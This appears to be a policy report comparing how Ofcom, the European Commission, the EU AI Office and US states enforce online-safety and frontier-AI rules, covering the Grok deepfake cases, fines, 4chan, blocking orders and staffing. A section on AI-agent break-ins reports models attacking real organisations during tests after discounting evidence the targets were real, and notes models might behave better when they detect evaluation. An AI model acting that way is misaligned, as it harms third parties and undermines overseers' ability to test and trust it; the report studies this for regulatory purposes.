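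The first quarterly report showed X meeting its targets for speed. But Ofcom (2026) had serious concerns in October about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A moderator can review a reported post within an hour and wrongly leave it up. Ofcom had secured a promise about speed, which is easy to measure, but it also needed one about the accuracy of X's decisions.

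### What Grok produced on X

The Grok case began with a feature that let X users alter photographs of real people by typing a request to the chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress women and children in pictures and put them in sexual poses. Because Grok replied on X, the images could spread immediately. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

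- 5 January 2026: Ofcom contacts X and asks for an explanation.
- 8 January: the Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok.
- 9 January: X limits image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers.
- 12 January: Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- 15 January: Ofcom acknowledges X's statement that it has stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.
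- 26 January: the Commission opens its own investigation.
- 14 October: Ofcom narrows its case.

X made its main change within three days of Ofcom formally opening its investigation, and before the Commission had opened a case. Ofcom wasn't solely responsible for the change. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* points out that California and other jurisdictions had also begun inquiries by then, and X was facing heavy public criticism. But the sequence suggests that a regulator's early, public steps can influence a company long before the regulator has to prove anything.

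The change was also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's separate website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were also sharing instructions for getting around the restrictions. An investigation that ended when X announced its fix would have missed these problems.

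### How each regulator framed the Grok case

Ofcom is investigating X as the platform where people shared the images. It asked whether X had properly assessed the risks, prevented illegal images from reaching users, removed them quickly and kept pornography away from children. Ofcom sent its first binding requests in the week after the investigation opened and sent more later (Ofcom, 2026). It also decided to test the service directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for researchers to use Ofcom's own accounts and devices in February and March.

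Ofcom could not bring the same case against xAI, Grok's developer, over the standalone chatbot, because of the Act's gap on private chatbot output. It could consider only whether xAI had broken the rule on age checks for pornography. The same model was therefore subject to different duties depending on where a user opened it.

The Commission's case concerns the decision to build Grok into X. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before adding features likely to have a critical impact. On the same day, the Commission widened its December 2023 investigation of X to examine the platform's recommender systems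 further.

Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. Her reading is persuasive for the version of Grok that answers users inside X, because its output appears in the same feed as everyone else's posts. The Commission should be able to establish fairly easily whether X sent a special assessment before the launch, but deciding which later harms a proper assessment would have prevented is much harder.

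### Where the Grok cases stand

Neither regulator has reached a decision. Vergnolle still treated the EU case as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding in its case, which is almost 11 months old.

In October Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the case without deciding whether X had broken them, though it may return to them. It had found that unverified accounts could, under certain conditions, see pornography behind X's age gates. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that X fixed this problem immediately, and that the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Ofcom will now concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints, and aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

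Narrowing the case was sensible if it brings a decision sooner. Ofcom got a fix for the age gates without spending months proving a breach. But the women and children in the images still have no official finding on whether X broke the law. Other companies that want to add an image generator to a social network also do not know how much testing is enough.

The May commitments do not fill this gap. Ofcom confirmed that they are separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

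### The break-ins by AI agents

The AI Office's first big test came from the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), reports that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

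Two failures therefore need investigating. People set up a test that was not isolated, and models carried on despite evidence that they might be attacking real organisations. A company can repair a test environment in a few days, but finding out why a model carried on, and whether its successor would do the same, takes much longer.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, disputes the word "simple". Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer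 extra questions about their duties.

The Office also launched channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could matter as much as the requests, because officials can only ask about a failed test if they know about it, and they may first hear of it from an employee.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Commission vice-president Virkkunen said on 14 October that the requests covered security, monitoring of how people use the models, and outside evaluation. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

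Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

If the investigations open this month, they will start about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. Ofcom opened its Grok case one week after contacting X. The comparison is a little unfair, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers when the first break-ins became public. The Office also faces a possible legal fight over the AI Act's research exemption before it reaches the facts. But much of the delay came after August, and the Office will need to be quicker to examine a system while the company is still using it.

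### Evaluating the model itself

The AI Office could shorten some of these cases by evaluating models directly under Article 92, a power that took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It must first consult the AI Board. Before requesting access, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's internal tests and safeguards. When it requests access, it must give reasons, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.

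The DSA also lets the Commission demand access to a platform's data and algorithms, and Commission officials tested TikTok's feed from the outside. But the law does not provide for a comparable evaluation of a model. Testers can give a model the same task hundreds of times, while no two tests of a feed are quite the same because a social network changes with its users and their posts.

In the break-in cases, an evaluator could build a properly isolated imitation of the incident and measure how often the model continues after finding signs that the target is real. The company's description of its safeguards cannot provide this rate, which matters because one in 20 would call for a very different response than one in 20,000.

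An evaluation could not show who configured the original test or when managers learned of the problem, so the AI Office would still need logs, messages and interviews. The model might also detect the evaluation and behave better as a result. The Office would have to test the version involved before the developer retired it, or order the developer to preserve it, much as the Commission ordered X to keep its Grok documents. The Commission's statement suggests that it has so far asked OpenAI and Anthropic only for information.

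### Cases that outlast the models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, an average of 93 days apart. At that rate, a developer would release seven more models during a case as long as the one that ended in X's fine, and ten during the 31 months the Commission took to reach its findings on scam advertisements. Even the TikTok Lite case, the quickest in the EU table, lasted longer than 93 days. There has already been one release since the AI Office made its requests in October, as Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

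A long investigation is less of a problem if it concerns the company's procedures. A laboratory that failed to isolate its tests in July may use the same staff, software and approval process for its next model. A decision on those procedures could still be useful in two years, while a finding about one model's safeguards would probably be out of date. The AI Office would do well to open cases about procedures and use individual models as evidence.

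### Interim measures

Both EU laws allow action before a case ends, but the DSA's provisions are clearer. Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence shows a breach at first sight. It must first have opened proceedings that could lead to a finding of non-compliance. Any order lasts for a fixed period, though the Commission can renew it.

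The Commission announced that it intended to order interim measures against TikTok Lite, and TikTok backed down before it was ordered to. When the Commission opened the Grok case, it warned that it could order interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. By then X had restricted the Grok account, which may have made the urgency harder to prove. A company can weaken the case for an emergency order by making a partial fix, so the regulator has to test quickly whether the fix works.

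The AI Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose models. The closest is Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. EU product rules that also apply here normally give a company at least ten working days to respond to a planned order, but in an emergency the regulator can act before hearing from the company.

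These powers suit a dangerous model that is already on sale. They would do little about a break-in during testing, because withdrawing a product does not stop its developer from running the next test. A narrower emergency order would be more useful. It would pause one kind of test until an outside engineer had confirmed that the test environment had no route to the internet. This might delay a laboratory by a few days, and the regulator would not have to decide whether the model itself was safe. The AI Act does not clearly provide for such an order. Commitments could achieve the same result if the company agreed. They should preferably require it to report every failure of isolation, so that the AI Office tracks the failures themselves rather than how quickly the company reads its alerts.

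## Fines, blocking orders and enforcement abroad

A company that loses a case can still refuse to pay. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on where it keeps its money, and in the UK this has so far mattered more than the legal maximum fine.

### Maximum and actual fines

According to MediaLaws, the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the OSA allows up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Qualifying revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the services the Act regulates. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines for developers of general-purpose models are capped at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

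The table applies each cap to two imaginary companies, with annual revenues of 5 million and 20 billion in the currency of each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Company earning 5 million | Company earning 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSA | £18 million or 10% | £18 million | £2 billion |
| DSA | 6% | €300,000 | €1.2 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €600 million |
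| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Below the revenue threshold | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Below the revenue threshold | $1 million to $3 million |

The OSA and the AI Act include fixed sums because a percentage of a small company's revenue would be too little to deter it. These sums apply to OSA providers with revenue below £180 million and AI developers with revenue below €500 million.

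Regulators usually fine far below the cap. Under its Penalty Guidelines, Ofcom sets fines to deter the company and others, taking into account the seriousness and duration of the breach and the company's size. In its first DSA decision, the European Commission considered the nature of the breaches, their gravity in terms of the EU users affected, and their duration. The AI Act uses similar criteria.

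Meta is already challenging how fines are calculated under the OSA. In October 2026 it told a court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties at an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The definition of worldwide revenue could be worth billions to Meta, but it doesn't affect a small forum, whose cap is £18 million either way.

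### What Ofcom has collected

On 6 October 2026 Ofcom told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, for a total of more than £7 million. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total fined.

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can collect a fine fairly simply by getting a court judgment for the debt and sending bailiffs to seize property. If the company has no UK assets, Ofcom may need police forces and private investigators in other countries to find out who owns it and what they own. Some providers have incorporated in places where the company register reveals very little, and Ofcom believes they did so to avoid enforcement. Even when Ofcom finds the owners, it needs a foreign court to recognise a British judgment.

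Ofcom's choice of targets explains much of its poor record of collecting fines. It went first for small services that posed specific risks to UK users, the vast majority of which are based overseas. Ofcom expects larger firms to pay more readily. That is plausible, since the biggest have assets in the UK, but two payments from 11 providers are little evidence for it, and large firms can also afford to litigate for years before paying.

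The collection rate understates the effect of the fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that four of the sites that had not paid had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged. Xgroovy, which Ofcom fined £730,000, added age checks. British children are better off if a site blocks UK visitors without paying than if it pays and changes nothing. But if nobody collects the fines, other sites have less reason to comply before Ofcom reaches them.

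### How a blocking order works

When fines fail, Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure, which works through other companies that the service depends on.

1. Ofcom establishes that the provider is breaking a duty under the Act and that the breach is continuing. Normally it will already have issued a final decision, which the provider has ignored.
2. Ofcom applies for a service restriction order. This tells named businesses, such as payment firms, advertising networks or search engines, to stop dealing with the service in the UK.
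3. If cutting off money and traffic would not be enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can apply for an access restriction order. This tells internet providers or app stores to block the service.
4. The court checks that the order is appropriate and proportionate, and the businesses then have to carry it out.

Ofcom can seek an interim order before it finishes its investigation, but it must show that a breach is likely and that the risk is too serious to wait. It told the peers that in practice an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one.

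Providers can easily avoid an order because it requires a continuing breach. A site that blocks UK visitors is no longer breaking the Act, so Ofcom cannot get an order against it, even if the site owes a large fine and could let British users back in the next day. Ofcom also cannot get an order against a site that adds proper age checks but never pays the fine for the months without them.

Ofcom suggested several changes to the Lords committee:

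- Courts could make orders in advance against a service that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.
- Ofcom could seek an order for an unpaid fine alone.
- For an interim order, Ofcom would need only grounds to suspect a breach, together with urgency and a risk of serious harm.
- An order could expand to cover copies of a site at new addresses without another hearing.
- In urgent cases, Ofcom could itself require a provider to take temporary action, without going to court first.

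The change on unpaid fines would probably help most. A site that earns money from British visitors would have to choose between paying and losing them. The change would do less against a site that has already left the British market, though the unpaid fine would at least stop it from coming back. The proposal on copies is also sensible, since a blocked site can reappear at a new address within hours.

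Lowering the threshold for interim orders is riskier. Blocking a forum also cuts off all the lawful speech on it, and a court would be doing this based on a suspicion. There is a stronger case for orders that restrict one function for a short period, with a quick hearing afterwards. Ofcom accepts that its proposed emergency power would need limits and safeguards.

### 4chan's refusal to pay

4chan is an American message board with anonymous posts and a reputation for extreme material. It has no offices or equipment in the UK. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that Ofcom thought the Act still applied because of 4chan's UK users. 4chan had told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were in the UK, the largest share of any country except the United States. That would be about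 1.4 million people in the UK.

- 14 April 2025: Ofcom formally demands 4chan's risk assessment for illegal content. It also asks for the company's worldwide revenue.
- 12 August 2025: Ofcom issues a provisional decision that 4chan has broken the law by not answering.
- Later in August 2025: 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sue Ofcom in Washington, D.C.
- 13 October 2025: Ofcom fines 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.
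- 19 March 2026: Ofcom imposes three more fines, worth £520,000.
- July 2026: Ofcom renews its demand for payment.
- 15 September 2026: a federal judge dismisses the lawsuit.

Ofcom confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that its first daily penalty against 4chan had reached the limit of £6,000. In March, it fined 4chan £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for gaps in its terms of service, according to *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (Ofcom, 2026). These fines brought the total to £546,000. Ofcom also threatened new daily penalties if 4chan missed a deadline of 2 April. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* gives the rates for two of the breaches as £500 and £200 a day until 1 June at the latest, which could have added £42,000.

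4chan has treated Ofcom's fines as a joke. Its lawyer reportedly said that it would pay the first one "When pigs fly", a remark that the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee read out to Dawes (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom sent payment details the following summer, the lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

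The lawsuit was more serious. Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* lists its main arguments. The forums claimed that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States because Ofcom had sent them by email instead of through the two countries' legal assistance treaty. They also argued that the Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and conflicted with the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

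*4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' case without ruling on the merits, because Ofcom is part of a foreign government and therefore generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge held that Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He said they wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

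Since 4chan has no property in the UK, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the fines, and 4chan could still raise its constitutional arguments there. Contreras noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks do not bind other courts, but they are discouraging for Ofcom. Dawes accepted in October that if foreign courts stand in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

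Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, calls this an admission that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and campaigns for a US law that would let Americans sue foreign regulators, but he is probably right about the fines. He overstates the wider point. By his own count, Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and only four, all his clients, have refused. Not all of the others complied in full, and some have presumably blocked the UK. Still, most companies evidently do not treat a British demand as worthless, whether because they want British customers or would rather avoid the trouble.

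Ofcom's remaining option is to have 4chan blocked. Blocking requires a continuing breach, a condition many other sites don't meet, but 4chan does if it still has no age checks. Byrne thinks Ofcom may try this and writes that 4chan has already accepted the consequences. Users could get around a block with a VPN, as he points out, but it would still keep out people who come across the site by accident, and it would not require an American court's help.

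### The fines on X and Temu

The European Commission has fined fewer companies than Ofcom, but much larger ones. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, roughly 15 times the total of all Ofcom's fines by October 2026. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the breaches. X sold its blue checkmark to anyone, which misled users about which accounts were genuine and exposed them to impersonation scams. Its archive of advertisements was too incomplete and unreliable for researchers to use. X also obstructed researchers who wanted its public data, partly by forbidding them to collect it automatically.

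Under the decision, X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. The Commission announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted X's measures, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This was more than seven months after the fine and over two and a half years after the case opened. X's conduct has therefore changed at least on paper, but the better test will be whether researchers can now get the data they request.

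It is less clear whether X has paid its fine. X had to pay or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed, and the Commission would only confirm that X was "cooperating", according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). A guarantee would secure the money, so the Commission is still in a much stronger position than Ofcom is with 4chan. But only Ofcom has published a collection rate, so the comparison between the two regulators' rates is less one-sided than it looks.

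X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the case is pending. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

The Commission also kept the decision secret. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026, and *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes it as a rare look at how the Commission builds a case. Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, had earlier asked for the document, and the Commission replied that publishing such decisions might make companies less willing to cooperate. Keeping it secret was a mistake, because a fine deters other companies only if they can see what it was for. It would have been particularly useful for them to see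 how the Commission responded to X's argument that it needed more guidelines before it could comply. The Commission answered that the DSA was enforceable as it stood, and AI developers should expect the same answer about the AI Act.

In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million over illegal products, about 19 months after opening the case. On 26 October it accepted Temu's plan to fix the problems, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu promised to analyse the risks of its marketplace, measure whether its safeguards reduce them, and examine whether its recommendations help illegal goods to spread. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

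The Temu fine matters for frontier AI because it shows that the Commission can punish a poor risk assessment as well as a visible breach. It has not yet shown that a better assessment makes products safer. In November the Commission opened a second line of criticism, with new preliminary findings that Temu had failed to take effective measures against illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). These findings could lead to another large fine before anyone knows whether fewer dangerous toys are on sale.

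### Collecting from AI developers

Regulators should find it much easier to collect fines from the leading AI companies than from 4chan. There are few of them, they earn a lot of money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices and paying customers in Europe. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine against the companies' assets there. The companies also want to sell to governments, banks and hospitals, which tend to avoid suppliers with unpaid fines.

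Even a fine that is collected may not deter the company. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could release a model six weeks early by cutting short its safety tests, and that the new model would raise its sales by 10% during those weeks. Releasing early would bring in about €230 million. If the developer sees a 30% chance that the Commission will impose the maximum fine of €600 million, the expected cost is €180 million, and it may not have to pay for years. On money alone, the developer does better by releasing early, and the advantage is larger if it expects a fine well below the maximum, as most fines have been.

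The American penalties would hardly affect such a calculation. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, which the same developer earns in about half an hour. The Paypers reports the same limit for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. These sums may be enough to enforce duties such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, where compliance costs little and a public violation is embarrassing. But SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, and following the framework could cost much more than $1 million.

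Enforcement is harder against developers of open-weight models outside Europe. Under the DSA, a company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative there, and MediaLaws notes that this representative can be liable for the company's breaches. The AI Act also requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative, even if the model is open. But a company that intends to ignore the law probably won't appoint one.

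In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

Many foreign developers have more to lose than 4chan. Alibaba releases open-weight models, but it also owns AliExpress, which accepted binding commitments under the DSA in 2025. The Commission could enforce a fine against Alibaba's European business. The developers most like 4chan give their models away and sell nothing in Europe, and raising the maximum fine would not make fines against them easier to enforce.

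### Taking a model off the market

A developer that refuses a Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall its model can be fined up to the same 3%. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE provides for such requests.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from EU customers within hours and return them to an earlier model. In the example above, this would take away the developer's European gain from the early release. But if the EU provided a fifth of the developer's sales, that would be only about €46 million of the €230 million. A fine based on worldwide turnover can also reach what the developer earned elsewhere. The Commission therefore needs the power to order withdrawal, to stop the danger, as well as the power to impose fines large enough to make the shortcut unprofitable.

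The Commission may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses have built into their products. The developer will know this, so it may not believe a threat of complete withdrawal. Threats of smaller restrictions are more credible. The Commission could ask the developer to switch off one capability, limit it to vetted customers, or stop accepting new users until the tests are complete. These restrictions would also be easier to defend in court as proportionate.

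Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model when this is "necessary and appropriate", so a developer cannot avoid a restriction just by ending the breach the day before, as it can under the British system. But the Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models contain nothing like Ofcom's orders against payment firms and internet providers. If a foreign developer ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission can only fine it, and fines are hard to collect abroad.

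Lawmakers could authorize blocking orders against the businesses that distribute a model, such as app stores, cloud providers and sites that host weights. These orders would work well against a chatbot or a paid service, but much less well against weights that people have already downloaded, because users can share the files privately and a criminal group needs only one copy. A recall might stop law-abiding companies from building on the model, which has some value, but it would not stop the most dangerous users.

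To prevent a harmful open-weight release, a regulator needs the test results while the developer still holds the only copy of the model. This requires early notice and cooperation, which are the hardest things to get from a developer with no business in Europe.

### When a company leaves

Companies can also threaten to withdraw. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but took this back within days. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer a new multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, in the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

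Companies' threats to leave Europe deserve some scepticism, because it is a large and profitable market. When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after negotiations in which the regulator got much of what it wanted, including clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

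A small forum may decide differently. If 7% of its visitors are British and compliance would cost more than they bring in, it makes sense to block them. The British public then loses whatever was good about the site. In her October 2025 evidence, Dawes counted such blocking as a significant protection for UK users, which is reasonable for pornography sites without age checks. The harm occurs when someone in the UK opens the site, so blocking UK visitors prevents it, except for those who use a VPN.

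The same reasoning fails for the worst risks from frontier AI. If a developer withdrew its model from Europe, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital or design a pathogen that spread across borders. An agent that escaped from a test in California could break into a server in Frankfurt, even if its developer had no European customers. Withdrawal would protect Europeans from some harms, such as those from a chatbot's conversations with a lonely teenager, but not from the catastrophes that the AI Act's code singles out.

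If a frontier developer left the EU market, the AI Office would lose most of its influence over it, because a company with no European sales has little reason to answer the Office's questions, share test results or accept its evaluators. When a pornography site leaves the UK, Ofcom can close the case and reasonably call it progress. The AI Office should treat a frontier developer's departure as a failure, and prefer penalties that the company would accept rather than leave the market.

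## The regulator's staff, money and independence

A developer that stays in the European market must send the AI Office its safety frameworks, test results and answers to the Office's questions, and the Office needs staff who can tell good answers from bad ones. A few days before the Office gained its powers, Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

### How many people do the work

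Ofcom's Online Safety Group had 283 people at the end of November 2025, according to Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request. That figure excludes staff in other departments who also work on online safety. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 2026* gives an online safety budget of £72.6 million for the year to March 2026, up from £41.6 million three years earlier.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked in 2025 on the DSA tasks that platforms pay for. Two-thirds were contract agents, whose jobs are usually temporary. That year the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and issued seven preliminary findings. It had opened 19 proceedings since 2023, which would have left the equivalent of only about seven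 full-time staff for each, even if they had done no other work. This partly explains why the cases take years.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of about £66 million a year but no statutory powers. It cannot require developers to hand over models or answer questions, and it cannot fine them.

The table divides each body's staff by the number of firms or services it oversees, taking a dozen as the number of frontier developers.

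| Body | Staff | Overseen | Staff for each | Can it compel answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Group | 283 | More than 100,000 services | Fewer than 1 per 350 | Yes |
| Ofcom, supervision teams (May 2025) | 60 to 70 | About 50 companies | 1.2 to 1.4 | Yes |
| Commission, fee-funded DSA work (2025) | 138 | 24 services | 5.8 | Yes |
| AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 | About 12 developers | 3 | Yes |
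| AI Security Institute, technical staff | More than 100 | About 12 developers | More than 8 | No |

The institute has the best staffing ratio, but it is the only body here that a company can lawfully ignore. The other ratios can mislead too. Ofcom has 283 people for 100,000 services, but it directly supervises only 40 of the best-known ones, according to *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026), by its online safety head. That is about seven people for each supervised service. The Commission's ratio counts services, and Meta and Google each run several, so its ratio of staff to companies is higher.

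Skills matter more than any of this. A few engineers who can simulate attacks on a model may learn more about it in a week than many lawyers could from the developer's safety report. But the regulator also needs lawyers to turn the results into a decision that survives an appeal, and the evaluation unit's 36 people cannot do both jobs for a dozen developers. The Commission tried to fill part of the gap in 2025 by inviting bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

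Headcount also leaves out access to models. Specialists who receive a model weeks before its release, with some safeguards removed, can find problems that a much larger team would miss with only the public version. Companies give the AI Security Institute early access voluntarily. The AI Office can demand access, but it needs enough people with the skills to use it.

### The difficulty of hiring

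More money would not necessarily solve the Commission's staffing problem. It charged platforms €58.2 million in fees to pay for supervision in 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, but spent €42.56 million on the tasks those fees cover, leaving more than a quarter unspent. The Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work during the year, later than planned, and 26 of them went to its offices in the member states.

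In April 2025 the European Commission was looking for 60 more people to enforce the DSA and had not finished any of the cases it had opened since December 2023, according to Euronews (2025). It had also admitted that hiring in 2024 took longer than expected. Spending on staff has nevertheless grown quickly, from €15.23 million in 2024 (European Commission, 2025) to €24.17 million in 2025.

Hiring is likely to be harder for an AI regulator than for a regulator of online platforms. The European Commission estimates that an official cost it an average of €237,657 in 2025 and a contract agent €126,839, including overheads such as buildings and IT. A leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Ofcom lists competition for technology and AI skills among its main risks, and in 2024/25 it used temporary staff to cover gaps in its online safety teams. A regulator probably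 can't compete on salary, but it can offer interesting work and the chance to see several companies' models.

### Who pays for platform regulation

Under the DSA, very large services pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the providers, mainly by their number of EU users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year.

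Because of the cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta has complained that profitable companies therefore pay a disproportionate share. ChatGPT's search function is now a very large service, but OpenAI would owe no DSA fee for any year that followed a loss-making one.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, partly over the Commission's method of counting users, and won on 10 September 2025. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and the parallel Meta case, the General Court held that the Commission should have set out this method in a delegated act rather than in the individual fee decisions. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

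The Commission still had money after the ruling because the judges kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for the time being. It had up to 12 months to correct its procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court also accepted the Commission's right to use a common counting method. The companies had therefore won on a point of procedure but still had to pay fees in principle. The Commission levied fees again in 2025 for its work in 2026, and in March 2026 it was still in court over fee decisions.

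In the UK, the OSA requires Ofcom's fees to meet its online safety costs and not exceed them. Until this autumn, Ofcom paid for the work out of receipts from radio spectrum licences, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) describes the new system:

1. A company pays if it earns at least £250 million worldwide from the regulated parts of its services, unless less than £10 million of that comes from UK users.
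2. Ofcom divides its costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all the companies that must pay.
3. Each company pays the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue.

More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year, and it sent the first invoices in October 2026. In July 2025 it expected to charge 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). At those rates, a company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million. Because the fee is based on revenue, a large company owes it even if it makes a loss.

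Ofcom can pass its costs on to the companies it regulates, but the government caps how much it can spend in total. The cap protects companies from having to fund an ever-growing regulator, but it also lets ministers limit enforcement without intervening in individual cases.

### Who pays for the AI Act

AI developers pay no supervisory fee under the AI Act, so the EU budget funds enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Enforcement therefore competes for money with the EU's other spending, and taxpayers pay to supervise some of the richest companies in the world.

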